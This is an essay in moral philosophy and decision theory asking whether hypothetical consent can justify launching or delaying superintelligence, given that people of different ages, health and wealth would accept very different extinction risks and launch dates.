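# Different stakes and different attitudes to risk as a problem for hypothetical consent to AI risk

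## Hypothetical consent and the person who is supposed to give it

In moral and political philosophy, to appeal to hypothetical consent is to justify doing something to a person by claiming that she would have agreed to it under certain conditions, such as being awake or better informed. Doctors rely on it when they treat unconscious patients, and philosophers have used it to explain why people might owe obedience to a state they never chose to join. More recently, it has been used in debates about advanced AI. If building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, carries some chance of killing everyone and some chance of making everyone's life much longer, a defender of going ahead can claim that a reasonable person would take that chance, and an opponent can claim that she would refuse. Both appeal to a single imagined person, but the result would affect about eight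 billion people, who differ in age, health, what they stand to gain and how much risk they will bear.

A person gives actual consent when she says yes or signs. Tacit consent is also actual consent. Cynthia Stark (2000) explains in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* that it consists of conduct that counts in the right setting as a sign of agreement, such as accepting the benefits of an arrangement. Hypothetical consent involves no act, only a claim about what someone would have done. It also differs from a real agreement about a hypothetical situation, such as a woman's promise to drive a friend to the airport if his car is still in the shop.

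Actual consent to AI risk cannot be obtained from everyone. Nobody can ask eight billion people, some of them are infants, and anyone who refused could not escape the consequences. Tacit consent is hardly easier to establish. Someone who uses a chatbot accepts a benefit, but that hardly amounts to accepting a chance of death, and many people don't use chatbots. Yet many specialists consider the risk serious. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey in which experts give judgments over several rounds), 272 experts gave five of 24 AI risks a probability above 10% of a catastrophic outcome, even if companies and governments adopt cost-effective safeguards. These estimates are not forecasts of human extinction, and bias may have inflated them. The experts placed primary responsibility for most of the risks on AI developers and on governments and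 regulators, so a small number of decision-makers would be taking the risk on behalf of everyone else, which is the kind of situation in which people appeal to hypothetical consent.

### The argument in three premises

The argument is easier to examine with a deliberately simple choice, "the gamble", in which someone decides whether to launch superintelligence in a single event. If they launch it, everyone dies immediately with probability $p$, and otherwise everyone gets a longer life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), starts from a choice like this, but grants that in reality there may be no single launch, only a series of smaller advances and deployments.

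The argument for taking the gamble on everyone's behalf then goes as follows:

1. An informed, reasonable person would accept the gamble.
2. That person represents everyone who would bear the risk.
3. What someone would accept under those conditions, others may do to her without asking.

It follows that a developer or a government may launch without asking anyone. An opponent of AI can use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. If a reasonable person would refuse the gamble, and she represents everyone, then a government may withhold superintelligence from everyone without asking, including from people who will die while they wait. Anyone suspicious of one version of the argument should be about equally suspicious of the other.

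Bostrom's conclusion is about the life expectancy of people now alive, and he does not argue from consent. He also cautions that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. But he illustrates it with a patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, and from that example it is very easy to conclude that we would all agree to the AI risk.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on $p$ and on the size of the prize. Premise 3 has a long literature and is probably too strong as stated. Premise 2, that one person can represent everyone, is usually accepted without comment, but it is the one to test because differences between people could make it false.

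### Three people, and a way of weighing a gamble

In a hypothetical group of three people, Ana is 25 and has about 55 years left to live without superintelligence. Ben is 50 and has about 30, and Carla is 80 and has about 9. If the gamble on superintelligence fails, all three die on the same day, but Ana loses roughly six times as many years as Carla. If nobody ever takes the gamble, Carla dies first.

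Economists and philosophers usually evaluate choices like this one by expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and a person who follows the theory picks the option with the higher average. She accepts the gamble when

$$(1-p)\,U(\text{long life}) + p\,U(\text{death now}) > U(\text{ordinary life}).$$

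Utility need not track years one for one. Suppose a doctor offers Ben a treatment that gives him 40 years with probability 0.9 and kills him immediately with probability 0.1. On average he would have 36 years with it and 30 without it, so if every year counts the same to him, he accepts. But perhaps he cares much less about the later years. Say that death now is worth 0 to him, 30 years are worth 100 and 40 years are worth 108. The treatment then has an expected utility of 97.2, which is less than 100, and he declines. Nothing in the theory makes either Ben unreasonable. (Some philosophers also think that a sensible person may give the worst outcome more weight than its probability, which is a further way for people to differ.)

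### How to build a representative person

The simplest way to replace the three people with one is to use an average. Global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom rounds the difference and works with a person who has 40 years left. He asks what would serve this person's interests on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, and finds that even a high risk could be worth accepting. The average is a sensible tool for a planner who wants to know how many years of life a policy adds or destroys. But it is an odd choice for a party to an agreement, because none of the three people has 40 years left and an average can't make choices.

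The economist John Harsanyi, in two papers of the 1950s, built something closer to a chooser. His starting point, as Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, reconstruct it, was a problem about bias. If a poor man recommends an income distribution that favours the poor, an outsider cannot tell whether he is being impartial. (The same goes for Carla if she recommends an early launch, and for Ana if she recommends a late one.) Take away his knowledge of his own position and the possible sources of bias go with it. Harsanyi's observer therefore imagines an equal chance of being each member of society, and of living that person's life with that person's preferences. When he considers life as Carla, he has to rank the options as Carla would. If he and everyone else follow expected utility theory, he ends up ranking policies by the plain average of everyone's utilities:

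$$W = \tfrac{1}{n}\,(U_1 + U_2 + \dots + U_n).$$

Suppose that launching would change expected utility by −10 for Ana, +2 for Ben and +14 for Carla, measured on a common scale (whether such a scale exists is controversial). The average change is +2, so Harsanyi's observer accepts the gamble on behalf of all three, even though Ana is strongly against it and would refuse. This is consistent with the method's purpose, which is to find the best policy on average.

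Mongin and Pivato report two further difficulties that bear on whether the observer can represent anyone. In Harsanyi's later work, the observer must ignore all his own preferences, which comes close to giving up his identity, so it is unclear who is making the judgment. He also needs some attitude to risk to evaluate a lottery over lives, and the theory assumes one. But attitudes to risk are subjective, so two impartial observers with different attitudes could rank the same policies differently.

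John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), took away more knowledge than Harsanyi did. His "original position" is an imagined meeting at which people choose principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own talents, tastes, ambitions or convictions. Rawls rejected Harsanyi's equal probabilities because he thought probability theory was the wrong way to represent this kind of ignorance. His parties instead follow a maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He meant them to settle basic principles of justice, so asking them whether to accept the AI gamble goes beyond the device's intended use.

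Rawls also described the parties as trustees for "you and me". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* explains the reasoning roughly as follows: I agree to let X represent me for certain purposes, X agrees that a system is legitimate, and so the system binds me. The argument depends on the first step, and Ana has appointed no one to accept or refuse the gamble for her. Rawls's answer was that we do in fact accept the conditions of the original position, or that philosophical reflection could persuade us to. That may be true for principles of justice, but it is less obvious that Ana, facing a possible death at 25, would accept a trustee who does not know that she is 25.

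These constructions may disagree. Harsanyi's observer looks at the average, while a maximin chooser looks at the worst case. So "a reasonable person would accept" has no definite meaning until someone picks a method, and that choice may determine the answer.

### One operation for everybody

Bostrom proposes comparing AI development to surgery instead of Russian roulette, the comparison several critics have used. His patient has advanced coronary artery disease. Without an operation, she can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that accumulates. With the operation, she may die during surgery, but if she survives she gains many years in better health. Whether and when she should have the operation depends on her tolerance for risk, how much she discounts later years, whether a more skilful surgeon may become available, and how much better her life would be afterwards.

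This is a better analogy than Russian roulette in one respect. A roulette player can put the revolver down and be safe, but declining the gamble on AI would not make anyone safe, because disease, ageing and other causes already kill 170,000 people a day by Bostrom's count.

The comparison is a poor picture of consent, though. Nearly all the variables on the list are facts about a particular patient, which is a large part of why surgeons ask the patient. Two people with equally bad arteries can decide differently without either making a mistake, and each decision affects mainly the person who makes it. Superintelligence is like a single operation that either everyone has or no one does. Carla is a fair match for the heart patient, but Ana is more like a healthy visitor who is operated on too and cannot refuse. Cancelling the operation out of respect for Ana would deny it to Carla, who may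 have wanted it badly. Whether the operation goes ahead or not, some people are imposing that choice on others.

Bostrom concedes the facts behind this objection. In a section on distribution, he writes that the best timing differs between people, since the old and the sick have less time to wait and people with poor lives have less to lose, and he acknowledges conflicts between groups. He adds that what people want may depart from their narrow interests, as when an old person prefers a later launch for the sake of a grandchild. These differences don't undermine his claim about the average, but they do mean that no single patient's decision could stand in for everyone else's.

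### Does an agreement that nobody made count for anything?

Even if one person could speak for everyone, it would still be unclear why her imagined agreement should license anything. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection to Rawls in *The Original Position* (1973), arguing that a hypothetical contract is not a weaker kind of contract but "no contract at all". He imagines a poker game in which the players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One player wants to throw the hand in, and the other refuses because he is about to win. The second player may well have agreed to throw it in if anyone had raised the matter beforehand. Dworkin thinks that saying so is just another way of arguing that throwing the hand in is fair, and that if the second player can answer that argument, his hypothetical agreement does not strengthen it.

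Another of his cases is closer to the veil of ignorance. On Monday I don't know what my painting is worth and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday I learn that it is valuable. A court cannot make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because I would have agreed on Monday. A person's antecedent interest, Dworkin's term for what is a good bet for her given what she knows at the time, changes as her knowledge changes. The gamble might be a good bet for a chooser who could turn out to be Ana, Ben or Carla, but that doesn't make it a good bet for Ana, who already knows which of them she is.

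Dworkin does allow that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give a transfusion if there is every reason to think that he would consent. The man loses nothing by not being asked, because his will already favoured the transfusion at that time and in those circumstances. AI mostly doesn't resemble this case, though supporters of the three-premise argument would presumably like it to. The doctor has evidence about one man who cannot speak, whereas most of the eight billion can speak for themselves, and some already object.

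Stark defends a limited role for hypothetical consent. She thinks it can show that people have reason to accept a principle, but it cannot license anyone to force the principle on them. Suppose a man weeds my garden uninvited and then demands $25 because I would have agreed to that price. Even if he is right that I would have agreed, he has no right to take the money. But my hypothetical agreement may still help show whether $25 was a reasonable price.

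In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, David Enoch (2017) considers the worry that hypothetical consent adds no justification of its own, because the reasons that would have led someone to consent already justify the act. He replies by comparing two unconscious patients who would both benefit from a transfusion but would refuse it. The woman is a Christian Scientist and would refuse on religious grounds. The man would refuse only because he is afraid of needles, a fear he regards as something to get over. To Enoch, treating the man seems fine, but treating the woman seems at least more troubling, because it goes against a commitment that is central to who she is. That commitment matters because it is hers, regardless of which faith she holds or whether its doctrine is true.

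Enoch uses such cases to distinguish two things that consent protects. Non-alienation is living in line with one's own deep commitments. Sovereignty is having the last word, even on something trivial. If he wants salt on his dinner and his daughter withholds it for the sake of his health, none of his deep commitments is at stake, but the decision was his. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the demand for non-alienation but never the demand for sovereignty, which depends only on what the person actually decides. He thinks that political authority is largely about sovereignty and calls attempts to base it on hypothetical consent "hopeless". A dictatorship would deny people sovereignty even if its rule happened to suit everyone's deepest commitments.

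A decision to launch superintelligence, or to forbid it, looks much more like an exercise of political authority than like giving a patient a transfusion. If Stark and Enoch are right, premise 3 is false as stated, and the fact that people would agree does not permit anyone to impose the gamble. It is still true, though, that if everyone would agree, that counts in favour of the policy, because it shows that people have reasons of their own to accept it and that it does not disregard what they care about.

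This retreat makes premise 2 more important. Stark describes the contract theorist as moving from what ideal agents would choose to what any actual agent has reason to adopt, and warns against idealising so far that the results no longer apply to actual people. The move works for Ana only if the ideal agent's reasons are also hers. Enoch's defence is more demanding still because it rests on the particular person's own commitments, so a doctor could not learn what the Christian Scientist would have wanted by consulting an average patient.

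### The dilemma

Anyone who wants a single agreement to the gamble has to decide what the imagined person knows about herself. One option is to suppose she doesn't know her age, her health, what she could gain or how she feels about risk, so that there is only one chooser and one answer. But the answer depends on an attitude to risk that somebody else supplied. The agreement may therefore not be Ana's, and she can reply, as the owner of the painting did, that it came from a person who lacked the information that matters most to her.

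The other option is to keep the facts. Then Ana answers as a woman with 55 years to lose and Carla as a woman with 9, and each can recognise the answer as her own. But there are now three answers, and they may conflict. Dworkin noticed a related problem in Rawls, which is that ignorance changes what it is in people's interest to choose, so a choice made in ignorance cannot show what is in the interest of people who know who they are.

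So a single agreement may not be Ana's own, and if we ask what each person would really agree to, their answers may differ. Neither problem is inevitable. If $p$ were one in a billion, Ana, Ben and Carla might all accept the gamble for their own reasons, and if it were 99.99%, they might all refuse. In either case, the facts about them could stay in without doing any harm. The seriousness of the dilemma depends on how wide the range is in between, where one of them would accept and another would not.

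## How much risk each person could accept, given what they stand to gain

To find that range, start with a person who cares only about how long she lives and values every year equally. She has $L$ years left without superintelligence and would have $S$ years left after a successful launch. If the launch fails, she dies at once and gets nothing. The gamble therefore gives her $(1-p)S$ years on average, and it is better for her when

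$$(1-p)\,S > L.$$

Setting the two sides equal gives the highest chance of catastrophe she could accept, which is her break-even risk:

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{L}{S}.$$

The risk at which a person breaks even depends only on the ratio between the years they expect now and the years they would expect if things went well. Someone who would go from 30 years to 40 breaks even at a 25% risk, and someone who would go from 30 to 60 breaks even at 50%.

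Bostrom runs this calculation for his average person with 40 years left, in a "go/no-go" model where superintelligence arrives now or never. He supposes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. A constant death rate of $m$ gives an average of $1/m$ more years of life, here roughly 1,400, so the break-even risk is $1 - 40/1400$, or 97%. He also considers a much smaller gain, from 40 remaining years to 60, in case ageing itself turns out to be hard to treat. The break-even risk is then $1 - 40/60$, or 33%.

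Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. Bostrom gives a year of life before the launch a quality weight $q_0$ and a year afterwards a weight $q_1$, so the formula becomes

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{q_0\,L}{q_1\,S}.$$

If AI goes well and leaves a person with 60 years to live, Bostrom calculates that they could accept a risk of up to 67% when those years are twice as good as life now, and up to 93% when they are ten times as good. With 1,400 years to live, quality hardly matters, because the acceptable risk is already 97% without any improvement and rises only to 98.6% or 99.7%.

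A weight of 2 is a stronger assumption than it looks. Life after the launch is twice as good for Ana only if she would give up two years of her present life for one year of the new one. If she would, the formula implies that she should accept a 50% chance of immediate death even if she gains no extra time. Many people would probably refuse, either because their lives are already better than the weight implies or because they don't treat risk the way the formula does.

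### Three people and three prizes

The figures below, which are not Bostrom's, come from applying the formula to Ana, Ben and Carla, counting every year equally and assuming no change in quality of life. The last row is for an imaginary person whose remaining years equal the mean for the three.

| | Years left without AI | Success brings 20 extra years | Success brings 100 years in all | Success brings 1,400 years in all |
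|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 25 | 55 | 27% | 45% | 96% |
| Ben, 50 | 30 | 40% | 70% | 98% |
| Carla, 80 | 9 | 69% | 91% | 99% |
| Mean of the three | 31 | 39% | 69% | 98% |

If they stood to gain 1,400 years, all three would accept almost any risk, and they would disagree only about risks between 96% and 99%. Ana needs about six times as high a chance of success as Carla (3.9% compared with 0.6%) because she has six times as many years to lose, but both chances are so small that the difference rarely matters. If they stood to gain 20 years, Carla would accept any risk between 27% and 69%, and Ana would refuse it. For one extra year, their limits are closer again, at about 2% for Ana and 10% for Carla. The gap is widest, at 42 percentage points, when the gain is around 22 years. Differences in stakes therefore matter most when the promised benefit is moderate. One representative person might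 be enough if superintelligence would bring something close to immortality, but she would represent the group poorly if it would bring a couple of decades.

Whether the three agree also depends on the size of the risk. At 10%, all of them would accept every prize in the table. They would disagree only about prizes between one extra year, which is enough for Carla, and about six, which is what Ana needs. Anyone who thinks the risk is that low has less reason to worry about differences in age, at least among people who count all years equally.

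The table also assumes that success would leave everyone with 100 years to live, which may not be true. If success instead doubled each person's remaining years, to 110 for Ana, 60 for Ben and 18 for Carla, all three would break even at 50%, and any of them could speak for the others. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones gives a similar example, in which a planner who doesn't discount the future accepts up to a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's life expectancy. But treatments might do much less for the old. Carla gets her 100 years only if medicine can reverse ageing. If it could only slow ageing, so that Ana had 100 years left and Carla had 12, Ana would still accept up to 45%, but Carla would accept only 25%.

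The first column is also uncertain, particularly for Ana. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026) explain in *United States Life Tables, 2024* that a life table for a real generation has to follow its members until the last one dies, and that the data for this are usually unavailable or incomplete. Most published life expectancies therefore apply the death rates of a single period to an imaginary group of people, which leaves out future medical progress. If ordinary medicine gave Ana another ten years, her break-even risk with the 100-year prize would fall from 45% to 35%. Carla's would hardly change, because she has less time to benefit.

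### What the average person agrees to

Suppose the prize is 100 years and the risk is 60%. Everyone then has an expected 40 years with the gamble. The average person has 31 years without it, so she agrees. Ben and Carla also gain, since they have 30 and 9 years without it. Ana has 55 years without it, so she would refuse. The average person's agreement overrides her refusal, and she loses 15 expected years.

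The average correctly reflects the rise in total years, from 94 to an expected 120, but gives the wrong answer for Ana. Relying on the average can also support a ban that is wrong for Carla. If the risk were 80%, everyone would have an expected 20 years, and the average person would refuse. Carla would happily swap her 9 years for an expected 20, but the ban would prevent her from doing so. Even Bostrom's 97% is a little too high for Ana, who would have an expected 42 years at that risk.

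The average is a fairly good guide for someone who cares about everyone else's years as much as her own. If all three people cared this much, each would break even at a 69% risk. Real concern for others is weaker and more selective, but it also moves people's break-even risks toward the average. Bostrom notes that we can love our parents and grandparents as well as our children and grandchildren, and he suspects that the two roughly cancel out. Suppose Carla is Ana's grandmother, and each values a year of the other's life at half a year of her own. With the 100-year prize, Carla's break-even risk falls from 91% to 76% and Ana's rises from 45% to 60%. The gap between them shrinks from 46 percentage points to 15.

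Concern for people who don't exist yet is harder to account for. A failed launch would prevent all future generations, so anyone who cares about them has a reason to accept less risk than the table suggests. Bostrom leaves this out by counting only the interests of existing people. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls that restriction "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless-looking conclusion as the mere result of a calculation. Whether or not that is fair to Bostrom, the restriction is a problem for arguments from consent, because many existing people care whether humanity survives them, and a prediction of what they would agree to has to include that concern.

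### Do later years count for less?

The table gives a person's thousandth year of life the same weight as their next year. Some people care less about a benefit the further away it is, even if they are sure to receive it. Economists call this pure time preference. Bostrom uses 3% a year as a medium rate, at which a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as this year.

This changes the 1,400-year column completely. At 3%, $L$ years are worth $(1-e^{-0.03L})/0.03$, and even an endless life is worth only $1/0.03$, or about 33 undiscounted years. For someone offered an endless life, the break-even risk simplifies to

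$$p^* = e^{-0.03L},$$

which is 19% for Ana, 41% for Ben and 76% for Carla if their remaining years are certain. To people who discount at this rate, immortality is a moderate prize, and they disagree about it widely. Bostrom's results for his average person drop in the same way. If waiting would make AI no safer, he finds that an immediate launch is best even at a 95% risk when all years count equally. With 3% discounting, never launching is best at 50%. Not everyone discounts like this, of course. Ana may not feel that being alive at 48 matters half as much to her as being alive now.

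A more drastic possibility is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which a person is like a cup that is full after a normal lifespan of around seventy years, so further years add little. It resembles the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which says that people who die before a normal age have missed out on their fair share of life. Unlike the cup, though, a fair share would grow if everyone started living to 500.

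Suppose years lived past age 90 count for nothing. Ana would live to 80 anyway, so even an endless life would give her only ten more years that count, and her break-even risk is $1 - 55/65$, or 15%. Ben's is 25%. Carla would live to 89 and could gain only one year, so hers is 10%. Carla, the oldest of the three, now has the lowest break-even risk, which reverses her order with Ana.

This reversal depends on treating everyone's date of death as fixed. Carla's nine years are an average that includes people who die next month and people who live to 100, and on the full cup view, years after 90 should not count. If she can expect only seven years that count, her break-even risk is 30%, and she is again more willing than Ana to accept risk. If the cup is full at seventy, Carla has nothing to gain or lose. Everyone's figures still fall from the very high levels in the 1,400-year column.

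Bostrom thinks the view is mistaken, and that it appeals to people because they confuse old age with the things that usually accompany it, such as illness, pain, loneliness and the loss of independence. If medicine restored people's health and vigour, and their friends and families were still around, he sees no reason why life should stop being valuable at seventy. He also cites a 1998 study in which Joel Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up in exchange for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. People who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated this reluctance. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

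The first argument seems right as far as it goes. People who are tired of life at 85 in poor health might feel differently at 85 in the body of a 20-year-old. The study is good evidence that many people past seventy still want to live, but it is weaker evidence about very long lives, because someone who values her eighty-first year may not care about reaching her eight-hundredth. The study is also a reason for caution about Carla. If she values her remaining years as much as those patients did, she has more to lose than an outsider might suppose, and people who speak for patients like her have tended to misjudge how much those years matter to them.

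Hypothetical consent raises a further difficulty for Bostrom, because Carla could sincerely disagree with him about the value of long life even if he is right. If she believes that ninety years are enough for anyone, that belief is her own, just as the faith of Enoch's Christian Scientist was his, and she would not consent to an agreement based on the value of 1,400 years.

### Illness and poverty

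Age is only a rough guide to what people have at stake. A 25-year-old with a disease that will kill her in five years has a break-even risk of 95% with the 100-year prize, which is higher than Carla's. If she is also in pain, the figure may be higher still.

The study of hospital patients suggests that outsiders should be careful about assuming illness has this second effect. A patient who would trade at most one month of a year for excellent health regards excellent health as at most 12/11 times as good as her present condition. By the break-even formula, better health alone would justify at most about an 8% risk of death. Patients with other illnesses may feel very differently, but outsiders would need to hear that from them.

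People in poor countries have less to lose in a more straightforward way. According to Bostrom, they have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, because their lives are shorter. They also stand to gain more from growth. Jones expresses the value of a year of life in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of her life is worth about $250,000, or around 6 years of consumption. Suppose another year of using AI would raise consumption by 10%, with some chance of extinction. She should accept if that chance is below $10\%/6$, or about 1.7%.

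How much the acceptable risk differs between rich and poor depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. Economists measure this with $\gamma$, which is higher when the value falls faster. With $\gamma = 2$, Jones's formula puts a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption for someone who consumes half the American average and at 13 for someone who consumes twice the average. The break-even risk for that extra year of AI is then 4% for the poorer person and 0.8% for the richer one. With $\gamma = 1$, the risks are much closer, at 1.9% and 1.5%. Jones concludes that poorer people would be more willing to take such gambles and richer people much less willing.

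The risk people could accept also depends on whether AI would bring them more money or longer lives. Jones models a single gamble in which AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and calculates the highest risk of extinction a planner should accept with death rates unchanged and with death rates halved.

| $\gamma$ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
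| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, wealth can improve a life only up to a ceiling, so even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% or 2.6%, respectively. Extra years of life are not subject to that ceiling. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that when $\gamma$ is above 1, a planner should tolerate very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth. That model makes the same kind of assumption about consumption, so it is not really independent support. If Ana is rich and healthy and expects AI to bring her mainly money, her break-even risk could be a few per cent, while Carla, who hopes for treatment, could accept ten times as much.

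All of this assumes that the benefits reach the people who need them. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but he sets the question aside. Unequal access could easily cancel the effect of poverty. A 25-year-old with 55 years left who thinks she has only a 50% chance of getting the 100-year treatment can expect an average of 77.5 more years if the launch succeeds. Her break-even risk is 29%, compared with 45% for someone who is sure to be treated.

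### Killing most people to benefit a few

For a person thinking only about her own survival, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no different from a plan that is certain to kill a random 10% of the population. Jones says that his model treats the two alike, but that many people feel they differ, which could justify accepting less risk. Bostrom accepts this equivalence in a footnote, allowing the probability of doom to be read more generally as the expected fraction of humanity that dies.

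A critic bases an objection on that footnote, using a case in which someone could give 3% of people another 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97% now. A person chosen at random would have an expected 42 years, more than the 40 they could otherwise expect, so the deal is an improvement by the go/no-go model's standard. Almost everyone would find it horrible. The critic adds that the AI gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody.

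Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out how benefits are distributed and the possibility that extra years are worth less to people who already have many, which is why his paper goes on to more complicated models. He also thought that killing people by lottery might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same. He added that a lottery gives everyone equal chances but very unequal outcomes, and some egalitarians object to unequal outcomes.

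The first reply describes the paper fairly, but allowing for the diminishing value of extra years does not remove the problem. It lowers the break-even risk, perhaps from 97% to 30%, and the critic can then ask about killing 30% of people. The difference between killing people and allowing them to die may help a government that decides not to interfere, but it helps a developer less, because the developer would launch the system. The point about unequal outcomes does separate the two cases, but no individual's break-even risk takes that inequality into account.

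That matters for consent, as the three people show. Suppose a lottery killed 95% of humanity and gave everyone else 1,400 more years. Each person would have an expected 70 years, more than even Ana has now, so Ana, Ben and Carla should all accept if only expected years count. But Ana might take a drug with those odds herself and still refuse to let anyone give it to the whole world.

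## When each person would want the launch, and how long each is exposed

Ana, Ben and Carla would all accept a 50% risk for a prize of 1,400 years rather than never have superintelligence. But if safety research makes a launch less dangerous every year, they might be able to take the gamble later at better odds. If they wait, some people will die before the launch, and Carla is much more likely than Ana to be one of them, so all three can accept the gamble and still disagree about when to take it.

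Bostrom turns this into a formula by assuming that the risk of a launch falls by the same fraction every year, and that each person's chance of dying from other causes stays constant. Someone who wants as many expected years as possible should then wait

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

years, where

- $p_0$ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone;
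- $r$ is the rate at which that chance falls (a fall of 10% a year gives $r = -\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105);
- $m_0$ is the person's yearly death rate before the launch, which is one divided by her remaining years, so 1/55 for Ana;
- $m_1$ is her death rate after a successful launch, here 1/1,400.

If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay and $t^*$ is zero.

To see where this comes from, suppose the risk has fallen to $p$ and Ana considers waiting a little longer. She gains because the risk keeps falling, at rate $rp$. She loses because she may die first, at rate $m_0$, and miss a launch that would have succeeded with probability $1-p$. (She also gets to live through the wait, which adds a small term, $m_1$.) Gains and losses balance when $rp + m_1 = m_0(1-p)$, which gives

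$$p = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

Each person has a level of risk at which they would stop waiting, and the starting risk only affects how long it takes for the risk to fall to that level. If the risk falls by 10% a year, Ana would stop waiting at 14%, Ben at 24% and Carla at 51%. With a starting risk of 10%, all three would want the launch today.

### Three dates and an average one

Suppose that a launch today carries a 50% risk, which falls by 10% a year. The figures below come from applying Bostrom's formula to the three people, and are not his own.

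| | Preferred wait | Risk on that date | Chance of living to see a successful launch on that date | Same chance if everyone waits 7.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 25 | 12.0 years | 14% | 69% | 67% |
| Ben, 50 | 7.2 years | 24% | 60% | 60% |
| Carla, 80 | none | 50% | 50% | 34% |

The last column uses the launch date that the average person would choose. The three have a mean of 31.3 years left, and someone with that many years left would wait 7.5 years. With that date, Ben's expected years hardly change, while Ana loses about 26 of her 977. Carla loses 224 of her 700, and she has a better than even chance of dying before the launch.

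That date is too late even for the group as a whole, whose total expected years are highest if the launch comes after about 4.8 years. Someone with the average number of years left would wait longer because their death rate is lower than the group's mean. Carla's death rate is so high that the mean for the three is the rate expected of someone with only 18 years left.

These dates are sensitive to how quickly the risk falls. If it halved every year, Ana would wait only 4.3 years, and Carla would also want to wait, for 1.9 years. If it fell by 2% a year, Ana would wait 4.7 years and Carla would not wait at all. Bostrom finds the same pattern for his average person. The longest delays come from intermediate rates, because very fast safety work soon removes most of the risk, while very slow work reduces it too little to justify a long wait.

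People would wait longer if success brought them fewer extra years of life. With 100 more years instead of 1,400, Ana would wait 19 years, Ben 10 and Carla less than one. Discounting future years at 3% has a milder effect. With 1,400 more years and that discount, Ana would wait 14 years, Ben 9 and Carla 1. Of all these changes, only rapid safety progress brings Ana's preferred launch date close to Carla's.

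### Real death rates

A constant death rate simplifies the arithmetic, but Carla's real risk of dying climbs steeply as she ages. The constant rate implies a 10.5% chance that she dies in the coming year. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses American death rates for 2023, puts the chance at 4.1% for a woman of 80 and 5.6% for a man. The tables by Arias and colleagues imply that 74% of Americans who reach 80 will also reach 85, compared with 57% under the constant rate.

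The error is even larger for Ana. The formula gives her a 1.8% chance of dying this year, about thirty times the real figure for a woman of 25. It overstates everyone's near-term risk of dying while they wait, so correcting it makes everyone's preferred launch date later. With women's death rates for Ana and Carla and men's for Ben, the waits become roughly 28, 14 and 3 years.

Carla does want some delay, but the gap between her date and Ana's has grown from about 12 years to about 25. Carla would be 108 at a launch on Ana's date, while a launch on Carla's date would lower Ana's chance of living to see a success from 93% to 63%. Ben, who has nearly the mean number of years left, is still the natural compromise, but his date still suits Ana much better than Carla. It would lower Ana's chance from 93% to 87% and Carla's from 55% to 22%.

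The figure of 28 years for Ana assumes that safety research keeps cutting the risk by 10% a year for almost three decades, but Bostrom expects progress to slow once researchers have dealt with the easier problems. If it did, Ana would have less reason to wait.

### A slowdown of a year or two

The delays in current debates are usually shorter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls for slower progress in AI capabilities. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they used "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels to advance alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend). He also knows the harm delay can do, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

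Amodei gives no probability of extinction, so suppose it is 20% today and success would bring 1,400 years of life. In Bostrom's model, a two-year delay is worthwhile for Ana if the risk falls to about 17%, and for Ben if it falls to about 15%. For Carla, it would have to fall to about 0.25%, or almost nothing. The three seem to be in serious conflict over even a modest slowdown.

Most of the conflict disappears when we use real death rates. A woman of 80 has about a 91% chance of surviving two years, so Carla gains from the delay if the risk falls from 20% to about 13%. Ana gains even if the risk falls only slightly, since almost no 25-year-olds die within two years. If Amodei is right that the extra time could greatly reduce the risk, a two-year slowdown is probably in Carla's interest as well as Ana's.

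The delay would not be in everyone's interest, though. About 21% of women aged 88 die within two years, which is slightly more than the assumed risk from AI. A typical woman of that age would lose expected years of life from the delay even if it made the launch perfectly safe, and so would younger people whose illness gives them a similar risk of death.

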